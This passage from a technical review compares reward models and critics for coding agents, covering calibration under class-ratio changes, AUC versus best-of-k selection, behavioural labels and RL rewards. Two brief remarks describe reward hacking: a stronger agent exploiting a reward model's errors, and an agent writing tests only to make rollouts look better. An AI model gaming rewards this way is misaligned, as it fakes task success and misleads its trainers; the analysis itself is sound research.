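| Passes to failures | Pass share in training | Flash (51.6%): gap | Flash: measured error | Max (67.0%): gap | Max: measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
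| 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 0.080 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.132 | 0.17 | 0.157 |
| 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.235 | 0.34 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.185 | 0.47 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.349 | 0.56 | 0.541 |

At 1:8, the gap for Max is 0.56 and the measured error is 0.541. Over all ten cases, the correlation between gap and error is 0.86.

The gap is really an upper limit on the error that the ratio alone can cause. A model with no information gives every rollout the training share, so its error equals the gap. A better model recovers part of the difference, because passes score higher and there are more of them in use. Suppose a model trained at 1:8 gives passes an average of 0.19 and failures an average of 0.10. Those scores average 0.11 on the training mix, as they should. On Max's rollouts they average 0.67 × 0.19 + 0.33 × 0.10 = 0.16, which leaves an error of 0.51. In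 general,

error = gap × (1 − difference between the average scores of passes and failures)

Four of the ten measured errors exceed the limit, so something besides the ratio must contribute. The two cases with almost no gap, 1:1 for Flash and 2:1 for Max, have errors of 0.132 and 0.121. These errors roughly indicate how much miscalibration remains when the pass shares match. It may remain because the test rollouts differ from the training rollouts or because the scores are too extreme.

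The calibration errors also don't fully follow the expected order. For Flash, the best calibrated ratio is 2:1 rather than 1:1, and for both agents, 1:4 is better calibrated than 1:2 when it should be worse. If each row is one reward model tested on both agents, this second reversal is a single odd result that appears twice, and the uneven results in the size experiment suggest that such odd results are common.

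Comparing the two agents within a row is a fairer test because the reward model stays the same. Max passes 15 percentage points more often than Flash, so a reward model that scores too low should have an error up to 0.15 higher on Max. The measured increases are 0.136 at 1:2, 0.114 at 1:4 and 0.192 at 1:8, an average of 0.147. At 1:1 the increase is only 0.025, and at 2:1 the error rises by 0.041 when it should fall. The pass share therefore explains most of the error when the training data has a much higher share of failures than the agent's rollouts, but little of it when the two shares are close.

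A similar effect appears when an agent learns to predict its own success. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training lowered a 7B agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, closer to its per-step success rate of 0.057. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, and uses AUC to check whether the agent also got better at telling successes from failures.

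A trainer can fix this kind of error without choosing a new ratio. In simulations, van den Goorbergh and colleagues also corrected their balanced models by adding a single fitted constant to the log-odds. With 200 graded rollouts from different tasks, a trainer could estimate that constant for a reward model with a standard error of about 0.15, which is small compared with a shift of 2.79. The correction matters for any system that stops once a score passes a threshold. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (Weiss and Provost, 2003) found that correcting decision trees trained on balanced classes cut their error rate by 10.6% on average, because it moved the cutoff to the right place.

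### Little effect on ranking

Adding the same constant to every rollout's log-odds doesn't change how the rollouts rank. If changing the class ratio only added such a constant, all five reward models would have the same AUC and pick the same rollouts. Their AUCs are close to each other.

The ratio could still affect ranking by changing how many pairs of passing and failing rollouts on the same task the data contains. If the trainer draws passes and failures at random from one pool, such a pair is included only if both of its rollouts are drawn. With the total fixed, the expected number of pairs is proportional to the share of passes times the share of failures, t(1 − t). A 2:1 ratio therefore gives 89% as many pairs as 1:1, while 1:4 gives 64% and 1:8 gives 40%.

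A shortage of pairs doesn't seem to have limited these models. If it had, 1:1 should have done best and 1:8 clearly worst, but 1:1 has the lowest AUC of all for Max and the second lowest for Flash. In best-of-32, which depends only on comparisons within a task, 1:1 beats 1:8 by three tasks for Flash and loses by two for Max, differences too small to show any effect. Perhaps even the 1:8 data had enough pairs, or the models, which train pointwise, learned mostly from comparisons across tasks.

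Older work on simpler models found similar results. Weiss and Provost trained decision trees on 26 datasets, changing the class ratio while holding the size fixed. An even split was among the best choices for AUC on 19 of them, and AUC changed fairly little near the best ratio. On census data, raising the rarer class from 10% to 70% of the training set increased AUC from 0.829 to 0.858, about the same range as in SWE-RM. AUC changed much more on some other datasets. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that balancing didn't improve AUC and that discarding data often lowered it.

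When examples of the rare class are limited, King and Zeng recommend keeping all of them and adding more of the common class, but rarely more than two to five times as many, because each extra example adds less. A team training a reward model with few passes therefore needn't discard failures to even out the ratio. It can train on one pass for every four failures and correct the scores afterwards, provided the training method doesn't make the model collapse to a constant answer, as happened with Nebius's critic.

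The best argument for the 2:1 ratio is therefore that it suits these two agents, which pass between half and two-thirds of the time. For a weaker agent that passes 10% of its attempts, a model trained at 2:1 would overstate the odds of a pass 18-fold, and a score of 0.50 would correspond to a pass probability of about 0.05.

### Equal selection, unequal AUC

Shum and colleagues compared two early reward models that had similar selection gains (4.7 and 4.5 points) but differed in AUC and calibration. Model A had an AUC of 0.764 and a calibration error of 0.077, while model B had an AUC of 0.669 and a calibration error of 0.210. The ratio experiment helps explain these differences.

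Both trained on 20,000 rollouts, but they differed in several other ways:

| | Passes to failures | Agents | Task sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier A | 2:1 | Mixed | Mixed |
| Verifier B | 1:4 | Claude only | SWE-rebench only |

The ratio can't explain much of the AUC gap, since moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUC by at most 0.016 in the ratio experiment. In a separate comparison, using only Claude's rollouts instead of a mixture of agents lowered it by at most 0.026. Training on SWE-rebench alone did slightly better than training on the mixture of sources. Even added together, the two losses account for less than half of the gap, so the rest may come from interactions between these choices or from chance. The ratio probably explains more of the difference in calibration, but not all of it. A model trained at 1:4 should score Max's rollouts too low, but B scored some too low and others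 too high.

Two reward models with similar AUCs can also differ widely in how well they select rollouts. When Shum and colleagues tested SWE-Gym's reward model on Flash's rollouts, its AUC was 0.776, close to SWE-RM's 0.783. But picking the best of 32 rollouts with SWE-Gym's model solved only 51.2% of tasks, slightly below a single attempt, while picking with SWE-RM solved 62.0%. This could happen if SWE-Gym's model mostly recognises easy tasks. The model is also limited to 32,000 tokens, so it may have been unable to score many of the candidates. The paper doesn't separate these two possible causes.

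### Rewarding an agent with the scores

Reinforcement learning worked with verifier A's scores as the reward and collapsed with verifier B's. Shum and colleagues attribute the difference to calibration. They argue that if a verifier is calibrated, so that rollouts it scores at 0.7 pass 70% of the time, then rewarding an agent with its scores gives the same update on average as rewarding the agent with the true outcomes.

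That doesn't follow, because the update also depends on which rollouts get each score. A reward model that gives every attempt at a task the same score, equal to the task's pass rate, can be perfectly calibrated, yet it provides no signal when training compares attempts at the same task. The argument about AUC has a similar gap. SWE-RM treats 1 − AUC as the share of pass–fail pairs that push the agent in the wrong direction, but it computes AUC over rollouts pooled from 500 tasks, while training compares rollouts within one task.

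Calibration can still affect training even when the ranking is perfect. The team's method samples 16 rollouts per task, subtracts the group's average reward from each and divides by the standard deviation. This cancels a constant added to the scores but not a constant added to the log-odds, which squeezes some scores together more than others. Take four rollouts and the shift that the formula predicts for a model trained at 1:8 and used on Max:

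| True chance of a pass | Weight in training | Score at 1:8 | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.40 | 0.36 | +1.70 |
| 0.6 | +0.20 | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | 0.06 | −0.53 |
| 0.2 | −1.40 | 0.02 | −0.85 |

The rollouts are still ranked in the same order, but training now discourages the second-best one instead of encouraging it, and the worst one gets a milder penalty. This would change what the agent learns, though it doesn't look severe enough to cause a collapse by itself.

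The main training experiment combined test results with SWE-RM scores. A rollout that passes its tests gets a reward of 1 plus its score, one that finishes but fails gets just the score, and one that doesn't finish gets the score minus 0.5. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, a pass always gets at least as high a reward as a failure. If all 16 rollouts on a task finish but fail, test results alone give no signal, while the scores can still rank the better failures higher. The scores also add noise, because dividing by the standard deviation turns even tiny score differences into full-sized weights.

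The agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the agent trained on test results alone, a difference of 15 tasks. SWE-RM's scores alone gave faster progress at first but a weaker finish than the combination. The same agents' results on four other benchmarks, as percentages of tasks solved, were:

| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
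|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The combined reward did best on all four, so its 3-point lead is unlikely to be due to chance in the selection of test tasks. It could still be due to chance in training, since the paper reports only one run per reward.

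The poorly calibrated model harmed the agent, but poor calibration may not be the reason. It was a third model, trained on only 5,000 of Claude's rollouts on SWE-rebench tasks at a ratio of 1:2, and it also had a lower AUC. A cleaner experiment would add a constant to SWE-RM's log-odds. This would worsen its calibration without changing its AUC or best-of-k, so any resulting harm to the agent would have to come from calibration.

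Good calibration at the start of training may also not last, because the agent's pass rate and habits change as it learns. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) tracked the reward error of a model that predicts the results of proposed research experiments and rewards another model for good proposals. When the predictor stayed fixed, its overestimate of the rewards grew sharply after step 64 and reached about 2.0 by step 96. When the researchers kept updating it with results from real experiments, the overestimate stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128.

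### Dockerless and its cap on failures

*Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) followed SWE-RM in limiting the class ratio. Its verifier, released in June 2026, judges a code change without running any tests. It writes two to four questions about the change, sends a sub-agent to search the repository for each answer, and then gives a verdict of 0 or 1, which it converts to a score as SWE-RM does.

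To create training data, a stronger model followed the same steps to judge code changes that the team had already tested. The team kept only the cases where the model's verdict matched the test result, then allowed at most four failing examples for each passing one. This filter removes some wrong grades, such as when a narrow test rejects a correct fix. It also removes the most convincing failures, because it drops wrong fixes that the stronger model judged correct.

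The paper credits the cap to Shum and colleagues' recipe, although their default was two passes per failure. It doesn't compare the cap with others. At the full 4:1 ratio, according to the formula, scores on a balanced test set would be too low by log 4 = 1.39 in log-odds, so a score of 0.20 would mean an even chance of a pass. The main test wouldn't reveal this, because it measures only AUC.

On a balanced set of 500 rollouts from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless had an AUC of 0.810, compared with 0.667 for the best earlier open verifier. Much of that lead probably comes from giving Dockerless the correct fix as an extra input alongside the candidate. Even without questions or exploration, its AUC was 0.783. General language models given the correct fix had AUCs of up to 0.759 without any training for the task. Because Dockerless needs a known fix, it can't be used to choose among attempts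 at a new bug, but it can be used to train an agent on bugs that have already been fixed.

In reinforcement learning, Dockerless scores worked about as well as running the tests. The starting agent solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, and training raised this to 62.0% with Dockerless scores and 62.4% with real test results. On SWE-bench Multilingual, the agent went from 47.7% to 50.0% with Dockerless and 51.3% with tests.

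## The OpenHands critic, tested only on tasks with both outcomes

A reward model's choice among attempts matters only on tasks where some attempts pass and others fail, so Wang and colleagues tested selection with their OpenHands critic, released in March 2026, only on those tasks. Two strong agents, one running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other Claude Opus 4.5, each made four attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Only 148 tasks had both a pass and a failure among their eight attempts.

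### How the other 352 tasks shrink a gain

The other 352 tasks are uniform and add nothing to a gain, so averaging over all 500 multiplies it by 148/500, or about 0.3. The best critic's lead over random choice was 15.9 points on the mixed tasks, which should shrink to 4.7 points overall. A second set of results in the paper, which appears to cover all 500 tasks, fits this closely:

| Best of 8 | 148 mixed tasks | All 500 tasks |
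|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 57.9% | 73.2% |
| Critic trained on outcomes alone | 63.6% | 74.8% |
| Critic also trained on behavioural labels | 73.8% | 77.8% |

These figures imply that about 280 tasks passed all eight times and about 72 never passed. Over the whole benchmark, the best critic's gain is only 4.6 points, so its 15.9-point gain on the mixed tasks isn't comparable with the full-benchmark gains in other papers. The share of the possible gain is easier to compare. The best critic captured 38% of it on the mixed tasks (15.9 of 42.1 points) and 37% on all tasks (4.6 of 12.4). SWE-Gym's reward model captured a little over half, though with a much weaker agent.

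### Good AUC, bad choices

A critic trained only on SWE-Gym rollouts had an AUC of 0.59 on SWE-bench, which is better than guessing. But on the mixed tasks, the rollouts it picked succeeded only 45.6% of the time, compared with 57.9% for random choice. With 148 tasks, the standard deviation of random choice is at most about 4 points, so the 12.3-point shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance.

Both numbers can be correct because the AUC pools rollouts from different tasks. Even if Wang and colleagues computed it on the mixed tasks alone, fewer than 0.7% of its pass–fail comparisons would be within the same task. They may have used a wider set, where that share would probably be even smaller. The paper's table lists the AUC under the mixed tasks, but it also gives a precision of 0.69 at a recall of 0.99, which suggests a set where about 69% of rollouts passed.

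The best-of-2 results show how badly the critic ranked rollouts within a task. When the two candidates have different outcomes, the critic picks the pass with a probability equal to its within-task AUC. So

gain over random = share of pairs with different outcomes × (within-task AUC − 0.5)

On a task with k passes in eight rollouts, k(8 − k)/28 of the pairs contain one pass and one failure. This fraction is between 0.25 and 0.57 for any mixed task. The critic scored 49.2% with two candidates, 8.6 points below random. If that figure averages over pairs drawn from the eight rollouts, its within-task AUC was at most 0.5 − 0.086/0.57 = 0.35, meaning it usually ranked the failure above the pass. Its pooled AUC stayed above 0.5 because it could recognise easier tasks or other differences between tasks.

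A good within-task AUC wouldn't guarantee good choices either. Suppose five of eight rollouts pass, and the critic ranks one failure first, then the five passes, then the other two failures. It orders 10 of the 15 pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67, but it picks a failure. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that best-of-k success on a single task depends only on the agent's pass rate and the critic's ROC curve for that task. The ROC curve plots the share of passes above each score cutoff against the share of failures above it. As k grows, if the curve is smooth and starts at zero, only its initial slope m matters:

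success rate = mp / (mp + 1 − p)

Here p is the task's pass rate, and m is a passing rollout's probability of getting one of the very highest scores divided by a failing rollout's probability of getting one. At a pass rate of 58%, a slope of 0.61 would lower the success rate to 46%. Dorner and colleagues also prove that results with few candidates generally can't predict results with many, because the two depend on different parts of the curve.

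### Behavioural labels for unlabelled rollouts

Wang and colleagues wanted a critic for everyday use, where there are often no tests to grade the work. OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that critics trained only on benchmarks transferred poorly to such work, with AUCs of 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes. The team therefore collected about 152,000 segments from 38,000 real conversations. A segment runs from a user's request until the agent declares the work finished.

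Their main outcome label is code survival, the share of the agent's added or changed lines that remain in the final merged code. If an agent writes 40 lines and 30 survive, the score is 0.75. The team tried three ways of training on it:

- Full survival: only a score of 1 counts as a success, so 0.75 is a failure.
- Half survival: a score of at least 0.5 counts as a success, so 0.75 is a success.
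- Exact share: the critic learns to predict 0.75 itself, with a squared-error loss.

Only about 4% of segments have this label, because the team has to trace the agent's code to particular commits. About 6% have a coarser label, which records whether the user's project merged the pull request that the segment contributed to.

To learn from the rest, the team defined 24 behavioural labels. Thirteen describe problems with the agent's work, such as insufficient testing, incomplete implementation or repeating a failed action. Nine concern the user's response, such as a request to undo the work, and two concern infrastructure faults. OpenAI's o3 model read each segment without its outcome and assigned the labels. The critic, a 4-billion-parameter model, then learned to predict the labels and, where available, the outcome. It predicts all the labels in about a second, compared with 17 seconds for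 o3.

The same idea could provide some contrast within tasks that are always passed or always failed. Suppose all eight attempts at a task fail, but three skip testing and two keep repeating a failed command. The behavioural labels would still distinguish some of these attempts, even though the outcome labels are identical. Behavioural labels also don't depend on the task's tests, which matters because an always-failed task may be faulty. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) found that tasks no rollout had solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests.

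However, the behavioural labels don't show which failed attempt came closest to success. The critic still has to learn how much each behaviour matters from outcomes on other tasks. Wang and colleagues didn't test the labels separately on uniform tasks, so the labels' benefit there is plausible but unproven.

### What the labels added

The table gives the success rate on the mixed tasks for each critic. The last column is the limit on within-task AUC implied by the best-of-2 result:

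| Training outcome | Behavioural labels | Pooled AUC | Best of 2 | Best of 4 | Best of 8 | Within-task AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym tests only | No | 0.59 | 49.2 | 44.2 | 45.6 | at most 0.35 |
| Pull request merged | No | 0.64 | 58.5 | 57.1 | 57.1 | at least 0.51 |
| Pull request merged | Yes | 0.64 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 72.1 | at least 0.66 |
| Code survival | No | 0.62 | 65.3 | 68.7 | 63.6 | at least 0.63 |
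| Code survival, exact share | Yes | 0.62 | 53.6 | 47.5 | 45.6 | at most 0.43 |
| Code survival, half | Yes | 0.66 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 72.1 | at least 0.66 |
| Code survival, full | Yes | 0.62 | 66.7 | 72.6 | 73.8 | at least 0.66 |
| Random choice | – | 0.50 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.50 |

Adding the labels raised the best-of-8 result by 15.0 points for the merge outcome and by 10.2 points for code survival (comparing the full-survival version with outcomes alone). The improvement is more convincing because it appears with both outcomes. Without the labels, the code-survival critic was only 5.7 points above random, which could be chance, and it got worse between four and eight candidates.

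The exact-share critic was also trained on the labels, but it picked rollouts as badly as the critic trained only on SWE-Gym. Its pooled AUC was 0.62, the same as the best critic's. Their best-of-8 results differ by 28 points, so pooled AUC would not have helped to choose between them.

The labels had less consistent effects on real-world outcomes. They raised the AUC for code survival from 0.65 to 0.69 in the full-survival version, but the half-survival and exact-share versions scored 0.54 and 0.51. The labels lowered the AUC for merged pull requests from 0.64 to 0.58.

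The paper also tests early stopping, which accepts the first attempt that the critic scores above 0.5. The best critic gained 17.7 points over random choice with an average of 1.35 attempts. But the SWE-Gym critic also gained 12.9 points this way, despite choosing worse than chance among eight rollouts. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the best-of-k results are easier to trust.

### Choosing the attempt or choosing the agent

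Each mixed task has four rollouts from Sonnet and four from Opus. If Opus passes all four times and Sonnet fails all four times, the task counts as mixed, even though neither agent's own attempts differ. A critic can then succeed just by recognising Opus. The results for each agent alone suggest that this matters a great deal. The figures are gains over random choice, in percentage points:

| Critic | Sonnet, best of 4 | Opus, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
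|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym tests only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Code survival, no labels | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Exact share, with labels | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |
| Half survival, with labels | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Full survival, with labels | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |

The exact-share critic did slightly better than chance on each agent but far worse on the two together. The drop must come mostly from comparisons between different agents' rollouts, presumably because the critic scored the weaker agent's rollouts higher.

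With four candidates from the combined pool, the best critic gained 14.8 points, compared with 3.9 and 2.6 when all four came from one agent. The choice of tasks could explain part of this difference. If the single-agent results include tasks where that agent's four attempts all had the same outcome, those tasks lower the average gain.

The paper doesn't report the score from always picking the stronger agent, which would be a useful baseline. It can be roughly estimated from the two critics that scored exactly 45.6%. If both nearly always picked the weaker agent, that agent's pass rate on the mixed tasks would be about 46%. The stronger agent's would then be about 70%, since the two average 57.9%, and always picking it would score within four points of the best critic. This is a guess, but the possibility makes the 15.9-point gain weak evidence about how well the critic chooses among one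 agent's attempts.

For that purpose, the single-agent gains are more relevant. Wang and colleagues emphasise that behavioural labels made the critic work across both agents. The full-survival version's small gains on both agents support this, but the half-survival version did slightly worse than chance on Opus. On Sonnet, the critic without behavioural labels did better than any version with them.

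### Signs of failure and causes of failure

Another model, o3, generated the behavioural labels. On held-out segments, the critic predicted o3's labels with an average AUC of 0.78, which shows that it learned to label segments as o3 does. This test didn't check o3's labels against human ones, so the critic may also have learned o3's mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also measured how success rates differ between rollouts with and without each label. In percentage points:

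| Label | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Repeating a failed action | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Misunderstood the request | −25 | −16 | −5 |

The first two labels barely predict real outcomes, and repetition is associated with slightly more success. The critic may therefore have learned that these behaviours are bad signs mainly from the 4,238 SWE-Gym rollouts in its training data.

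Differences between tasks could produce some of the benchmark associations. Agents may repeat themselves more and fail more often on hard tasks, even if repetition doesn't distinguish the worse attempts at the same task. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) found this problem with rollout length in 9,374 rollouts by 19 agents on the same 500 tasks. Other studies had linked longer rollouts to failure, but the relationship reversed when Mehtiyev and Assunção compared successes and failures on the same task.

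Reading the relevant code before editing it and checking the result afterwards still predicted success in their same-task comparisons, which is encouraging for labels such as insufficient testing. But the comparisons were between different agents, and these habits depended more on the agent than on the task. Testing may therefore partly be a sign of a stronger agent, which is the same problem as with Sonnet and Opus.

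*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on whether testing itself makes the difference. In its experiment on SWE-bench Verified, changed prompts asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 started writing them on 93% of tasks and solved 359 tasks, the same number as before. Kimi stopped writing them on 68% of tasks and solved 13 fewer, a drop of 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 6.4 to a gain of 1.2.

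If skipping new test files lowered success by 21 points, Kimi's success rate should have fallen by about 14. The experiment makes an effect that large unlikely, but it can't exclude a smaller one. The experiment also changes only part of what the label covers, because an agent that writes no new test files can still run existing tests or check its work in other ways.

A behaviour that predicts failure can help choose among finished rollouts, whether or not it causes the failure. If an agent tends to skip testing when it has misunderstood a bug, skipped testing is a useful warning even if testing wouldn't have helped. Using the score as a training reward is riskier, since the agent could learn to write tests that make the rollout look better without fixing more bugs.

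Real outcomes were also more useful than the critic's scores for selecting training data. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an agent that solved 46.6% of SWE-bench Verified. Training on segments chosen by the critic raised this to 47.8%, a gain of six tasks. Training instead on the same number of segments with full code survival raised it from 46.6% to 50.4%.

### When most work partly succeeds

In real conversations, whether an attempt counts as a success can depend heavily on where the trainer draws the line. *The Verification Horizon* covers 125,528 conversations between engineers and a coding assistant, with outcomes judged by a language model:

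| Outcome | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Full success | 32.6% |
| Partial success | 57.8% |
| Failure | 8.6% |
| User gave up | 1.0% |

The ratio of passes to failures is about 9:1 if partial successes count as passes and about 1:2 if they count as failures. Code survival also requires a cutoff. The full-survival and half-survival critics gave similar results on SWE-bench, but its tests allow no partial success, so this doesn't show that the choice of cutoff is harmless.

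The conversations are only partly comparable to graded rollouts. Each may contain several requests, though half of the conversations ended within three exchanges with the user and 90% within eight. Some count as partial successes because the user had moved on to new work that was still unfinished. The conversations also aren't repeated attempts at the same task, so we can't tell from the outcome shares how often a task would have both passes and failures. The Qwen Team did find 9,253 contrasting pairs for preference training, about seven for every 100 conversations.

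The Qwen Team trained its agent directly on users' positive and negative responses instead of using them to train a reward model. The team argues that users' intentions are too varied for a fixed reward model to capture, and that a stronger agent would learn to exploit the model's errors. The agent scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% with ordinary fine-tuning. This method needs no learned score during training, but it provides no way to choose among new attempts before a user has seen them.

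## SWE-Critix, trained where most attempts passed

Pan and colleagues left most of their failed SWE-Gym rollouts unused because they had so few passes to match them with. With stronger agents, failures can be the scarce outcome instead. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a coding verifier, SWE-Critix, on a collection in which 155,000 of 258,000 rollouts passed, and they left out about half of the usable passes. SWE-Critix judged 78% of its test rollouts correctly, but 66% of those rollouts had passed, so predicting a pass every time would have been right 66% of the time.

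### How many issues have both outcomes

The rollouts come from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), a dataset made for training agents to imitate successful attempts. The open model Qwen3-Coder-480B produced the dataset by working on 51,201 issues (tasks built around a bug report) in the OpenHands framework. The whole dataset cost about $130,000 to collect, or 50 cents per rollout.

| Source of issues | Issues | Attempts per issue | Passed in one attempt | Solved at least once |
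|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 4,216 | 8 | 62.9% | 80.3% |
| SWE-smith | 37,221 | 4 | 58.8% | 64.9% |
| SWE-rebench | 9,764 | 8 | 57.5% | 73.9% |

Hu and Chong first dropped the 16% of rollouts that ran past 64,000 tokens or ended without a submitted code change. They set aside a fifth of the issues for testing. For supervised training, they drew one passing and one failing rollout from every remaining issue that had both. That set contains 10,390 rollouts, so 5,195 (13%) of the roughly 41,000 issues outside the test set had both a pass and a failure.

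Part of the reason is how the data was collected. SWE-smith supplies nearly three-quarters of the issues and has only four attempts at each. The length limit also removed mostly failures, since failed rollouts take 18% to 28% more steps on average. The makeup of the test set suggests that the limit discarded about 29% of all failures but only 7% of passes. An issue with three passes and one very long failure would count as always passed.

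Even so, the issues are heavily skewed. At most about 24% of the SWE-smith issues can be mixed after four attempts, even before the filter, whereas 85% would be if every issue had a 59% pass rate. The agent solved 64.9% of these issues at least once but passed only 58.8% of attempts, so failures on issues it did solve make up 6.1% of all attempts. Each mixed issue has at least one failure in four attempts, so at most 4 × 6.1% of the issues can be mixed.

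The Nebius collection from 2025 suggests that more attempts would help only to a limited extent. It used the same model and a slightly newer version of OpenHands on SWE-rebench issues, with about 11 attempts at each. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found both passing and failing attempts on 1,741 of its 6,306 issues, or 28%. Nebius reports that the agent solved 3,792 issues at least once, so it always passed about 33% and never passed 40%. Nearly three-quarters of the issues therefore have no contrast, even though the collection's overall pass rate of 48% looks almost ideal.

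### Equal classes from different issues

After supervised training, Hu and Chong used reinforcement learning on about 109,000 rollouts. They included all the remaining failures, then added passes in rounds, taking one from each issue that still had any, until there were as many passes as failures. The agent had solved roughly 28,000 of the training issues at least once, so a typical solved issue contributed about two passes, however many it had. SWE-Gym's limit of two passes per task had a similar effect.

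Sampling this way spreads the passes over many issues, but it doesn't match them with failures on the same issues. In CoderForge-Preview as a whole, about three-quarters of the failures come from issues that the agent never solved. Most of the passes in the balanced set must come from issues that it always passed. Once the supervised set has taken one pass and one failure from an issue with four attempts, both outcomes remain only if the attempts were evenly split. The verifier could therefore earn much of its reward by recognising which issues the agent can solve.

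Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, used a stricter method on the Nebius collection. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to predict failure partway through a rollout, using one pass and one failure from the same issue in each training step. A version that read only the issue description ended up with the same loss as always predicting 50%, so the model could no longer use the shortcut of predicting from the issue alone. But a version that also read recent messages from the first 20,000 tokens of the rollout ranked attempts on the same issue no better than chance.

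Balancing passes and failures within each issue prevents a reward model from doing well by recognizing the issue alone, but the rollouts must still contain information that distinguishes passes from failures. Finished rollouts contain more of it. When Srinivasan and colleagues scored each finished rollout by how much of the known fix its edits overlapped, the within-task AUC was 0.62.

### Turning a comparison into a single judgment

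SWE-Critix reads one finished rollout, writes out its reasoning and answers YES or NO. For the supervised stage, a stronger model, GPT-5.5, wrote the reasoning after reading a passed and a failed rollout together. For each rollout, it summarised what the agent did, classified any mistakes from a fixed list of types, and explained why the attempt succeeded or failed. Hu and Chong had it compare rollouts because earlier studies found that language models judge pairs better than single answers.

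They then rewrote each comparison as separate judgments, so each training example contains one rollout, its analysis and the correct answer. They started the verifier from a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model and trained it with the usual next-token loss to reproduce the analysis and the answer.

This is a neat way to use contrasts between rollouts of the same issue in pointwise training. In the weekday example, GPT-5.5 could compare an agent that handled the year 1900 correctly with one that didn't, so the training example for the failed rollout could point to the missing rule, which a reader can confirm from the code.

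Some differences, though, are visible only in the other rollout. For example, the passing agent might update a wrapper in a file that the failing agent never opened, as in the Django failure that Nebius described. The verifier would then learn to give a reason that it couldn't have found in the rollout it was given. Hu and Chong plan to check whether the verifier's explanations are grounded in evidence, but they haven't yet.

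Reinforcement learning used only the test results. The verifier wrote eight responses to each rollout, and each response earned +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong or unreadable one. On a balanced set, the average reward is r₁ + r₀ − 1, where r₁ (recall on passes) is the share of passed rollouts that get a YES and r₀ (recall on failures) is the share of failed rollouts that get a NO. The verifier therefore gains nothing by always giving the same answer, as with Nebius's balanced data.

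### The score for always answering YES

Of the 43,445 test rollouts, 28,741 passed. A verifier that answers YES every time is therefore right 66% of the time. Hu and Chong don't report this baseline, but their counts make it easy to add:

| Verifier | Accuracy | Recall on passes | Recall on failures | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always YES | 66.2% | 100% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 before training | 56.6% | 85.4% | 0.3% | 42.9% |
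| After supervised training | 65.6% | 67.3% | 62.4% | 64.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.1% | 85.2% | 64.1% | 74.7% |

Supervised training raised accuracy from 57% to 66%, about the same as always predicting a pass, though the model got 220 fewer rollouts right than that constant prediction. It still learned a good deal, recognising 62% of failures, up from almost none. Accuracy understates this progress because two-thirds of the test rollouts passed, so recall on passes counts twice as much as recall on failures.

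Balanced accuracy is the plain average of the two recalls. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) recommend it in *Balanced Accuracy* for choosing language-model judges because it doesn't depend on the class ratio and is 50% for any judge that always gives the same answer. Precision does depend on the class ratio. On the test set, 82% of SWE-Critix's YES answers are correct. With the same two recalls, that would fall to 21% for an agent that passes 10% of its attempts.

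The untrained model scores below 50% only because many of its answers were unreadable and counted as wrong. About 14% of its responses were unreadable according to the counts in the results, although the paper's text gives 9.6%. More than 99% of its readable answers were YES. Teaching it only to format its answers correctly would have raised its accuracy to about 66%, the same as the supervised model's, without teaching it anything about failures.

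Reinforcement learning brought a clearer improvement, although nearly all of it was on passes. Recall on passes rose by 18 points and recall on failures by less than two. Results also differ by source:

| Source | Always YES, accuracy | Supervised model, accuracy | Final model, accuracy | Final model, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 67.8% | 51.8% | 62.4% | 59.6% |
| SWE-rebench | 65.5% | 71.4% | 78.4% | 78.0% |
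| SWE-smith | 66.1% | 66.1% | 81.5% | 76.5% |

On R2E-Gym, the final model is less accurate than the constant answer. Its balanced accuracy is 60%, so it has only a limited ability to tell passes from failures.

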